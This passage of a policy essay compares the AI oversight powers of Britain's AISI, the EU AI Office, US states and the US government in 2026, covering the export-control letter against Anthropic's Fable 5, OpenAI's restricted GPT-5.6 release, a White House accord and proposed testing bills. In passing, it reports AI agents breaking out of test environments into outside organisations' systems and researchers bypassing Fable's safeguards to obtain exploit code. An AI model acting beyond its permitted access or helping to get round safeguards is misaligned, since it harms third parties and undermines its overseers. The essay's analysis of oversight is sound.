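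Neither institute can compel a test, so legal powers can't explain the difference between them. AISI has a little under $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times as many staff. It is also closer to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers therefore get expert help from AISI and have reason to think ministers will listen to it.

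The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because developers choose which findings to publish. CAISI may have found flaws that it or the developers kept private, especially if the flaws concerned national security.

Cooperation also works best when both sides want the same thing. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Computer Weekly that AISI tests systems with developers so that they can fix weaknesses before the systems are widely used. Developers want to know about these weaknesses, particularly if an attacker could exploit them. It is less clear what happens when AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees. In October Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but no British law gave AISI the power to enforce this.

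AISI's staff may also avoid confronting developers, as the SEC's staff may have done with Bear Stearns. Outsiders can't easily tell, because an objection the staff never raised would leave no record.

Even so, a power to test models might not have prevented the incidents of 2026. Some of the test environments were badly configured, and the government believes existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer left a test computer connected to the internet. An audit of the developer's safeguards would have been more likely to find this kind of mistake.

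Testing also carries risks, as an incident at AISI showed. AISI had deliberately given an agent internet access, and the agent did things its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, published the results of its investigation and began adding stricter limits and live monitoring. A body that could demand any model would need to keep those models at least as secure as their developers do.

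### The European Union's stronger powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that supply the European market. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on August 2, 2026. A later amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product, but enforcement against model developers began on time, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

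The Act lets the Office increase the pressure in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
3. It can order the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate (Article 101).

This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, and the Office need not work through every step in order. It normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before restricting a model. It can act sooner in an emergency, so the power can work somewhat like the stop order that NHTSA once sought.

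The European Commission can evaluate AI models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for a first offence, whereas the FTC could not fine Facebook at all in 2011.

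Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, described the Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On August 24 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, reported that more than 30 developers received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had not joined the Office's voluntary talks or published the required summaries of their training data.

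The requests show what a legal power can add to voluntary oversight. The Office could question companies that had stayed out of the talks, and could threaten to fine them for misleading answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed reporting by Euronews, the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

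Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents arose in testing or development environments. But a developer may test a model that it is already selling, or one closely related to it, so the exemption may not apply. The dispute could limit the Office's authority over the kind of hazard that worried governments most in 2026.

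The Office has not publicly gone beyond information requests. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Developers can't yet know how readily it would order one. If several years pass without a recall, that record will be as hard to interpret as the FDA's record on food.

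Strong powers also don't guarantee that an agency will hear about a problem. In July, shortly before the Office could enforce the AI Act, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its new powers more actively.

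A European recall would also apply only in Europe. Anthropic or OpenAI could withdraw a model there and keep running it in the United States, including in the test environments where the incidents began. California's suspension of Cruise likewise applied only in California.

### State laws that rely on reports

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings.

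Developers must also send that office summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could matter a good deal, because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. But *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't routinely check them. The exemption has a purpose, since a published report might show attackers how to repeat an incident.

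Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, so the state can act against a developer that breaks its promises, as the FTC does under its ban on deception. Because publishing is mandatory, a large developer can't escape enforcement by promising nothing, as it could under the FTC's law. But it can still publish a framework that promises little, and a vague one would be hard to violate.

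Verification is the main point of dispute over SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules, with companies designing their own safeguards and public bodies checking their claims.

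The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because Ziosi and colleagues also want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state can currently require developers to make claims about safety, but it has little means of testing them itself.

New York and Illinois have each added to California's approach. New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois requires audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The center thinks the states deliberately coordinated their laws, and that together the laws bring American regulation closer to the EU's. Illinois passed its law in mid-2026, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026), so there has been little time to see how well its audits work. Their effectiveness will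 depend largely on what the auditors examine, as the outside assessments of Facebook showed.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep technical limits out of statutes, but a less convincing objection to testing or audit powers, which let officials examine whatever a developer has built without specifying in advance how it should work.

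Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG warns that federal action could override some existing state laws. If it did, developers would no longer have to send those states incident reports. CAISI has no power to demand such reports.

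## How the US government restricted AI models in 2026 without a testing law

CAISI can't order an AI developer to do anything, but in June 2026 other parts of the US government limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used export control law against one company and made a request, backed by a threat, to the other. Congress had not passed a law that let anyone compel a test.

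### The order of June 2

In May the Trump administration was considering a system that would give the government first access to powerful new models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the president had no clear authority to make it compulsory. Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject basing it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act. The Defense Production Act of 1950 looked more promising, since President Biden had used it in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order Trump later rescinded. But that act mainly lets the government make industry supply what national defence needs. It also lets officials inspect a firm's books and property, typically to find weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier doubted that this covered vetting an AI model.

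They recommended a voluntary two- to three-week test run by CAISI. They expected developers to agree because no company would want to skip a federal test and then be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks. Their argument about compulsory testing is persuasive, but it did not cover export controls, which the administration used five weeks later to halt a release.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony because he worried the order would slow American AI. The draft contained a 90-day review, which The Next Web described as mandatory and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described as voluntary. A mandatory review would have needed a basis in existing law, because an executive order can't give agencies powers that Congress has not granted.

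The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the review to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The head of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models had hacking abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing those models to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

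The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, so the order didn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to join or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order mentions CAISI's parent institute but not CAISI itself, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios why.

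### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

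Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department normally does this through public rules, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce can send these letters without their approval.

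This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, 2026). The requirement included "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a licence to share the models with some of its own staff. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

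The directive applied only to foreigners, and Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

The letter relied on a legal power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule for exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, the danger Lutnick named (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

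Both grounds were open to challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign spies. But it finds no precedent for using that reason to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its own export control bureau had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. The three opinions would probably have hurt the department more in court than the bill, much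 as the FDA's past denials of authority hurt its tobacco rules.

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires, what technical tests the decision was based on, and what Anthropic would have to do to get it reversed.

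### How access came back

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check these claims.

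Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to certain trusted partners. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and users got Fable back the next day.

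Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide computing power for tests, and quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Some of these promises continued earlier work. A testing law might require much the same of every developer, but these promises came from one company, which could later withdraw them.

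No court ruled on the letter. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026), claiming that the order went beyond the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

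### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the same day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected to need government approval for each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). It accepted this as a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

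Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model publicly without agencies' approval. The letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave Altman reason to take that warning seriously.

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't say what they were (Fortune (2026)). The testing may therefore have made the model safer, but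 outsiders can't tell how.

### A framework that only some companies have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by August 3 and discussed it with more than ten companies the next day, but did not plan to publish it (Fortune (2026)). The June order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

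Officials have a fair case for hiding the threshold. Publishing it could show foreign governments what American testers can measure, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Neither reason justifies hiding the deadlines or how a company can object to a finding. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favours large companies, which have read the rules their smaller rivals may one day have to follow. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

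The framework also exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so the exemption takes away officials' only chance to act on what a test finds. This may do little harm while open models are less capable than closed ones, but they could catch up quickly.

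It was also unclear who was in charge. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were sharing the work. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and work with Congress on a law.

### The accord and its auditors

Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a board committee at each company review the results.

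Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Like the road safety agency's 2016 list, the accord mentions new legal powers without asking Congress for them.

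The promises had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then.

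The accord and its dates are voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had looked at anything. If a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit, the FTC could perhaps call that deceptive, but it couldn't fine the company for a first offence.

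Still, the accord covers companies' own safeguards and test environments, which the June order did not. Auditors can inspect these as well as the models, but how much they find will depend on what the companies let them see.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics say the government has created a licensing system while denying that it has. The law firm HSF Kramer calls the review "not-so voluntary", because a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that it was in effect a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

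The best evidence for this came from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

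The administration responds that companies decide when to release their models, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary. Kessler told the hearing that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models' risks, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An informal system can also adapt faster than a statute, which matters when a model's abilities may surprise even its developer. Altman called OpenAI's talks with officials a "collaborative back and forth", though a company that needs the government's goodwill has a reason to describe such talks favorably.

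The critics describe the companies' choices more accurately than the administration does, although the administration is right that OpenAI broke no law by planning a wide release. In late June, a developer had good reason to think that releasing a model against the government's wishes would lead to a shutdown, and OpenAI acted accordingly. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers for 18 days. Neither company had the usual protections of a licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal.

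This lack of protection can also weaken the government's threat. Suppose that waiting for a review costs a developer $50 million in lost sales, and a shutdown after launch would cost it $200 million. If skipping the review carries a 40% risk of a shutdown and cooperating cuts the risk to 5%, cooperation saves $70 million on average, so the developer waits. If cooperating only cuts the risk to 20%, it saves $40 million on average, so the developer does better to launch at once. The figures are invented, but Anthropic did receive the letter even though it had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch.

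### Whether the missing power held the government back

On one reading, the government didn't need a testing law. It stopped Fable three days after release and gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. By comparison, California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, and NHTSA took 28 months to get Tesla to recall Autopilot. A stop order written into law by Congress would not have been much faster.

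On the other reading, export controls were the wrong tool, and using them caused the government serious problems. Export controls apply to foreigners, yet the letter also cut off Americans, including companies that were using Mythos to defend their systems. The letter and the evidence behind it were secret, and access returned before any judge could rule.

An export letter may not work as well again. It removed Fable from American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell users' nationalities. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect that information, HSF Kramer notes. A developer that could sort its customers by nationality could keep serving Americans, including any American criminals. The legal argument about foreign military intelligence would also fit poorly with a model whose main danger was that its agents broke out of test environments on their own. And an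 export letter couldn't make a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing.

The link between the letter and CAISI's tests is uncertain. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's findings could have justified the letter. But CAISI was not allowed to publish its assessments, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts. The testing may have mattered more for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely only after CAISI had examined it further.

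The second reading seems closer to the truth, because the government lacked a procedure for finding out whether it was right, not because it was too slow. If other models could do everything described in the Amazon report, officials took a widely used product off the market for 18 days and made hardly anyone safer. If officials had better evidence than Anthropic knew of, a procedure that let the company respond could have confirmed it.

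Hearings can be quick, which weakens the usual objection that a serious flaw might do damage while they take place. The stop order that the Transportation Department proposed in 2014 gave manufacturers at most ten days to reply before a final decision, less time than the dispute over Fable lasted.

The five conditions yield different results for the White House and CAISI. In the table, "the missing power" means a statutory right to test a model and halt its release.

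| Condition | White House and Commerce Department | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to act | Yes | Unclear, since it reportedly thought Fable's safeguards strong |
| Existing powers could not do the job in time | No for halting a release, yes for compelling a test | Yes, it had no compulsory powers |
| The missing power could have done it in time | Yes | Yes |
| Would have used the power | Probably | Unclear |
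| Nobody else closed the gap | No, developers agreed to tests | No, developers agreed to tests and the Commerce Department halted Fable |

By this test, the missing power did not constrain either of them in June. But the test measures only whether someone stopped the hazard, not whether the halt was broader than necessary or mistaken.

CAISI is also in a much weaker position than the table suggests, because it relies on other officials to use powers it lacks. If a developer refused a test, CAISI would have to persuade Lutnick or the White House to threaten the company. They might refuse for reasons unrelated to the model, or impose export controls that CAISI's own testers thought unnecessary.

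## Which powers the evidence supports giving AI oversight bodies

Members of Congress have proposed replacing the government's informal pressure on AI developers with powers written into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Part of the case for such powers is what happened to earlier regulators that lacked them.

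### The argument from earlier regulators

The argument has four premises:

1. Missing powers held earlier agencies back when a firm's interests differed from the regulator's.
2. AI oversight bodies lack similar powers.
3. AI resembles the earlier cases in the ways that matter.
4. AI oversight bodies would use the powers competently.

If all four premises are true, legislatures have good reason to grant the powers. But if each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. The powers might still be worth granting for other reasons.

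The main objection to premise 1 is that many agencies failed for other reasons. Companies or states usually took dangerous self-driving cars off the road before NHTSA could have done so, and the FTC left Facebook alone for years when it could have sought fines. But in other cases the agency had clearly decided to act. FDA had already written its tobacco rules when the Supreme Court ruled that it lacked the power to issue them. The FTC consistently fined first offenders where the law allowed it, as in children's privacy cases. The evidence therefore supports the premise well for rules and fines, but less well for stop orders, which NHTSA might never have used against Tesla.

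In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force a model off the market within hours. This doesn't contradict premise 2, because export controls can't compel a test and CAISI doesn't control them. The premise is false for the European Union, whose AI Office already has these powers, so the argument mainly concerns the United States and Britain.

Premise 3 is harder to defend because AI differs from cars and websites. NHTSA learned about Autopilot's problems from repeated crashes, and the FTC could read any website's privacy policy. An AI body may not see small failures before a large one, and it can't buy an unreleased model. These differences make testing and audit powers more valuable, but the lack of agreed tests counts against requiring approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that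 the proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that don't yet exist. NHTSA faced the same problem in 2016, when it had no standards for judging driving software.

The closest earlier case is the SEC's voluntary supervision of five investment banks. With compulsory powers, the SEC would probably have enforced the same inadequate standard. The case therefore supports giving AI oversight bodies the power to find out what a developer is doing more than the power to approve what it does.

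Premise 4 has the weakest support. The White House removed CAISI's head after four days, and the Commerce Department made Fable unavailable for 18 days on evidence that Anthropic disputed. Britain's AISI is the best counterexample, but its record of finding flaws for willing developers doesn't show how well it would judge a release its developer was determined to make.

Doubts about an oversight body's competence matter more for powers that do more harm when used by mistake. An unnecessary audit wastes employees' time, but an unnecessary shutdown takes a product away from everyone who uses it.

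### Recalling a model

Anthropic could switch Fable off for everyone because it hosted the model on its own servers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

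The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary order restrictions on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and could apply only where a specified safeguard was missing. In the Fable dispute, such an order could have blocked certain coding requests until Anthropic improved its safeguards, while leaving the model available for other uses.

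A recall largely fails once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that a computer needs to run the model. Under the July text, an order would normally extend to modified versions. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone unconnected with the developer who had downloaded a copy months earlier doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, and officials might not know the copy existed.

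A partial recall works for some hazards but not others. Suppose people have downloaded 10,000 copies of a model, and officials get 95% of them deleted. If the fault is bad medical advice and every copy gets similar use, the recall prevents about 95% of the future harm. If the danger is a few users trying to build a weapon, it may prevent very little, because those users have the strongest reasons to keep their copies. In a car recall, by contrast, each unrepaired car endangers only the people in or near it.

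Theft could defeat a recall in the same way, even for a model the company never published. The July text would require developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours, but reporting the theft wouldn't recover them. Auditing the developer's security beforehand would do more good.

Acting before release is therefore much more valuable when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The July text lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report on the model's risks. But the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time, leaving officials no time to respond.

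A compulsory waiting period would give them that time, but it would also delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models. American law also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing similar weights. These drawbacks seem worth accepting only for the few models whose misuse could cause a catastrophe. For hosted models, officials can let more releases go ahead and correct mistakes afterwards, unless the harm would come too quickly for a recall.

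### What auditors learn by consent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR soon used this access to reach a conclusion that Anthropic had not published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an auditor can evidently criticise a company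 even when it depends on that company's consent.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up their work. The reason is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research could also serve as instructions. But the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the best evidence for it.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but examiners work under laws that a bank can't opt out of, and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's position is closer to that of the SEC staff who supervised Bear Stearns.

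In November OpenAI made agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

The agreed scope of an assessment may matter more than the redactions, because a reader can see that a company has removed something from a report but may never learn about a system the assessor didn't examine. An assessor who looked only at finished models, for example, could easily have missed the badly configured test environments behind some of the break-ins of summer 2026.

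Employees can sometimes reveal what their employer didn't show an auditor. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the FRONTIER Act omitted whistleblower protections that an earlier draft had included. The bill wouldn't protect the job of an employee who reported a danger to the regulator.

A law can protect secrets from competitors and still let the government see them. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report any material limits on its access. The developer could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version of the report, but the regulator and the attorney general could demand the full report and the evidence behind it. If these rules had applied to METR's assessment, officials could have checked the evidence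 that Anthropic withheld from the public.

Each developer would hire its own verifier, so it might choose a lenient one. To discourage this, the bill requires the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, which gives it a strong reason to report faults. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which weakens their incentive to be careful.

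The most serious objection to compulsory audits is that developers may become less candid. A company that now volunteers early doubts about a model may show officials only what the law requires if they can use its disclosures to punish it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June draft from the U.S. House science committee, offers strong protection against this. It would keep testing voluntary and stop any federal, state or local government from using information a developer shared for testing to regulate the activities the information concerns.

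This protection would encourage openness, but it goes too far. If a test revealed an immediate danger, officials might be unable to use the result to order the developer to stop. A narrower rule could bar fines based on voluntary disclosures while allowing emergency orders. Officials would also need the power to audit companies that disclosed nothing. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can make every company accept independent monitors.

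### Testing models that never go on sale

A law that requires tests only before public release would miss models a company uses only internally, including those that help build their successors.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This makes sense because a company may try many versions of a model during development, and officials who visited only before each launch could miss most of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies more on paperwork. It would require large developers to send the regulator a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. Verifiers would also assess the internal use of the largest developers' models.

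The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim believes this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. None of the earlier agencies had a comparable power, so their history is little help in judging it. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop later models. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would at least provide evidence on whether officials need the stronger power.

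People also disagree about who should do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competing verifiers might well invent better tests than a single agency would. But AISI has developed useful tests inside a government, and a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for fees. The lack of settled tests is a stronger argument against a fixed pass mark than against government testing.

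### When a deadline cancels the test

A testing law must also specify what happens if the tester is late. If the developer may release its model once a deadline passes, the testing power is effective only if the tester has enough staff to finish on time.

Suppose an office has 24 testers who each work 48 weeks a year. Each review takes six testers four weeks, so the office can run four reviews at once and finish 48 a year. The law allows it four weeks for each model. All these figures are invented.

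| Models submitted in a year | Person-weeks per review | Most reviews the office can finish | Models released without a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| 60 | 24 | 48 | 12 (20%) |
| 40 | 48 | 24 | 16 (40%) |
| 60 | 48 | 24 | 36 (60%) |

The number of person-weeks might double because newer models can do more and so need more tests. In general, the office can review every model only if

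*n* × *w* ≤ 48 × *s*,

where *n* is the number of models submitted in a year, *w* the person-weeks each review takes and *s* the number of testers. When the left side is larger, the power starts to lapse, although the law still says that every model needs a test.

The table's figures are also based on models arriving evenly through the year. If six arrive in the same week, the office can start only four reviews, and it will miss the deadlines for the other two because no testers will be free in time. Covering that week would take 36 testers, 50% more, though the office might have too little work for them the rest of the year. A developer could try to avoid a review by submitting its model in a busy week.

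If the law makes the release wait instead, every model is tested but a queue forms. With 60 models a year and room for 48, the office falls 12 reviews behind each year. A model submitted at the end of the first year would wait about 12 weeks for its review to begin. The developer would lose sales during the delay. The delay could also reduce safety if the model would have helped companies find flaws in their own systems.

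A better rule would let the office choose which models to test and extend a deadline once if it explained in writing why a model might be dangerous. In the second row of the table, the office could then skip the 12 models that seemed least risky rather than whichever 12 arrived at busy times. It would need reliable information about the models to rank them by risk, which is another reason to pair testing with audits.

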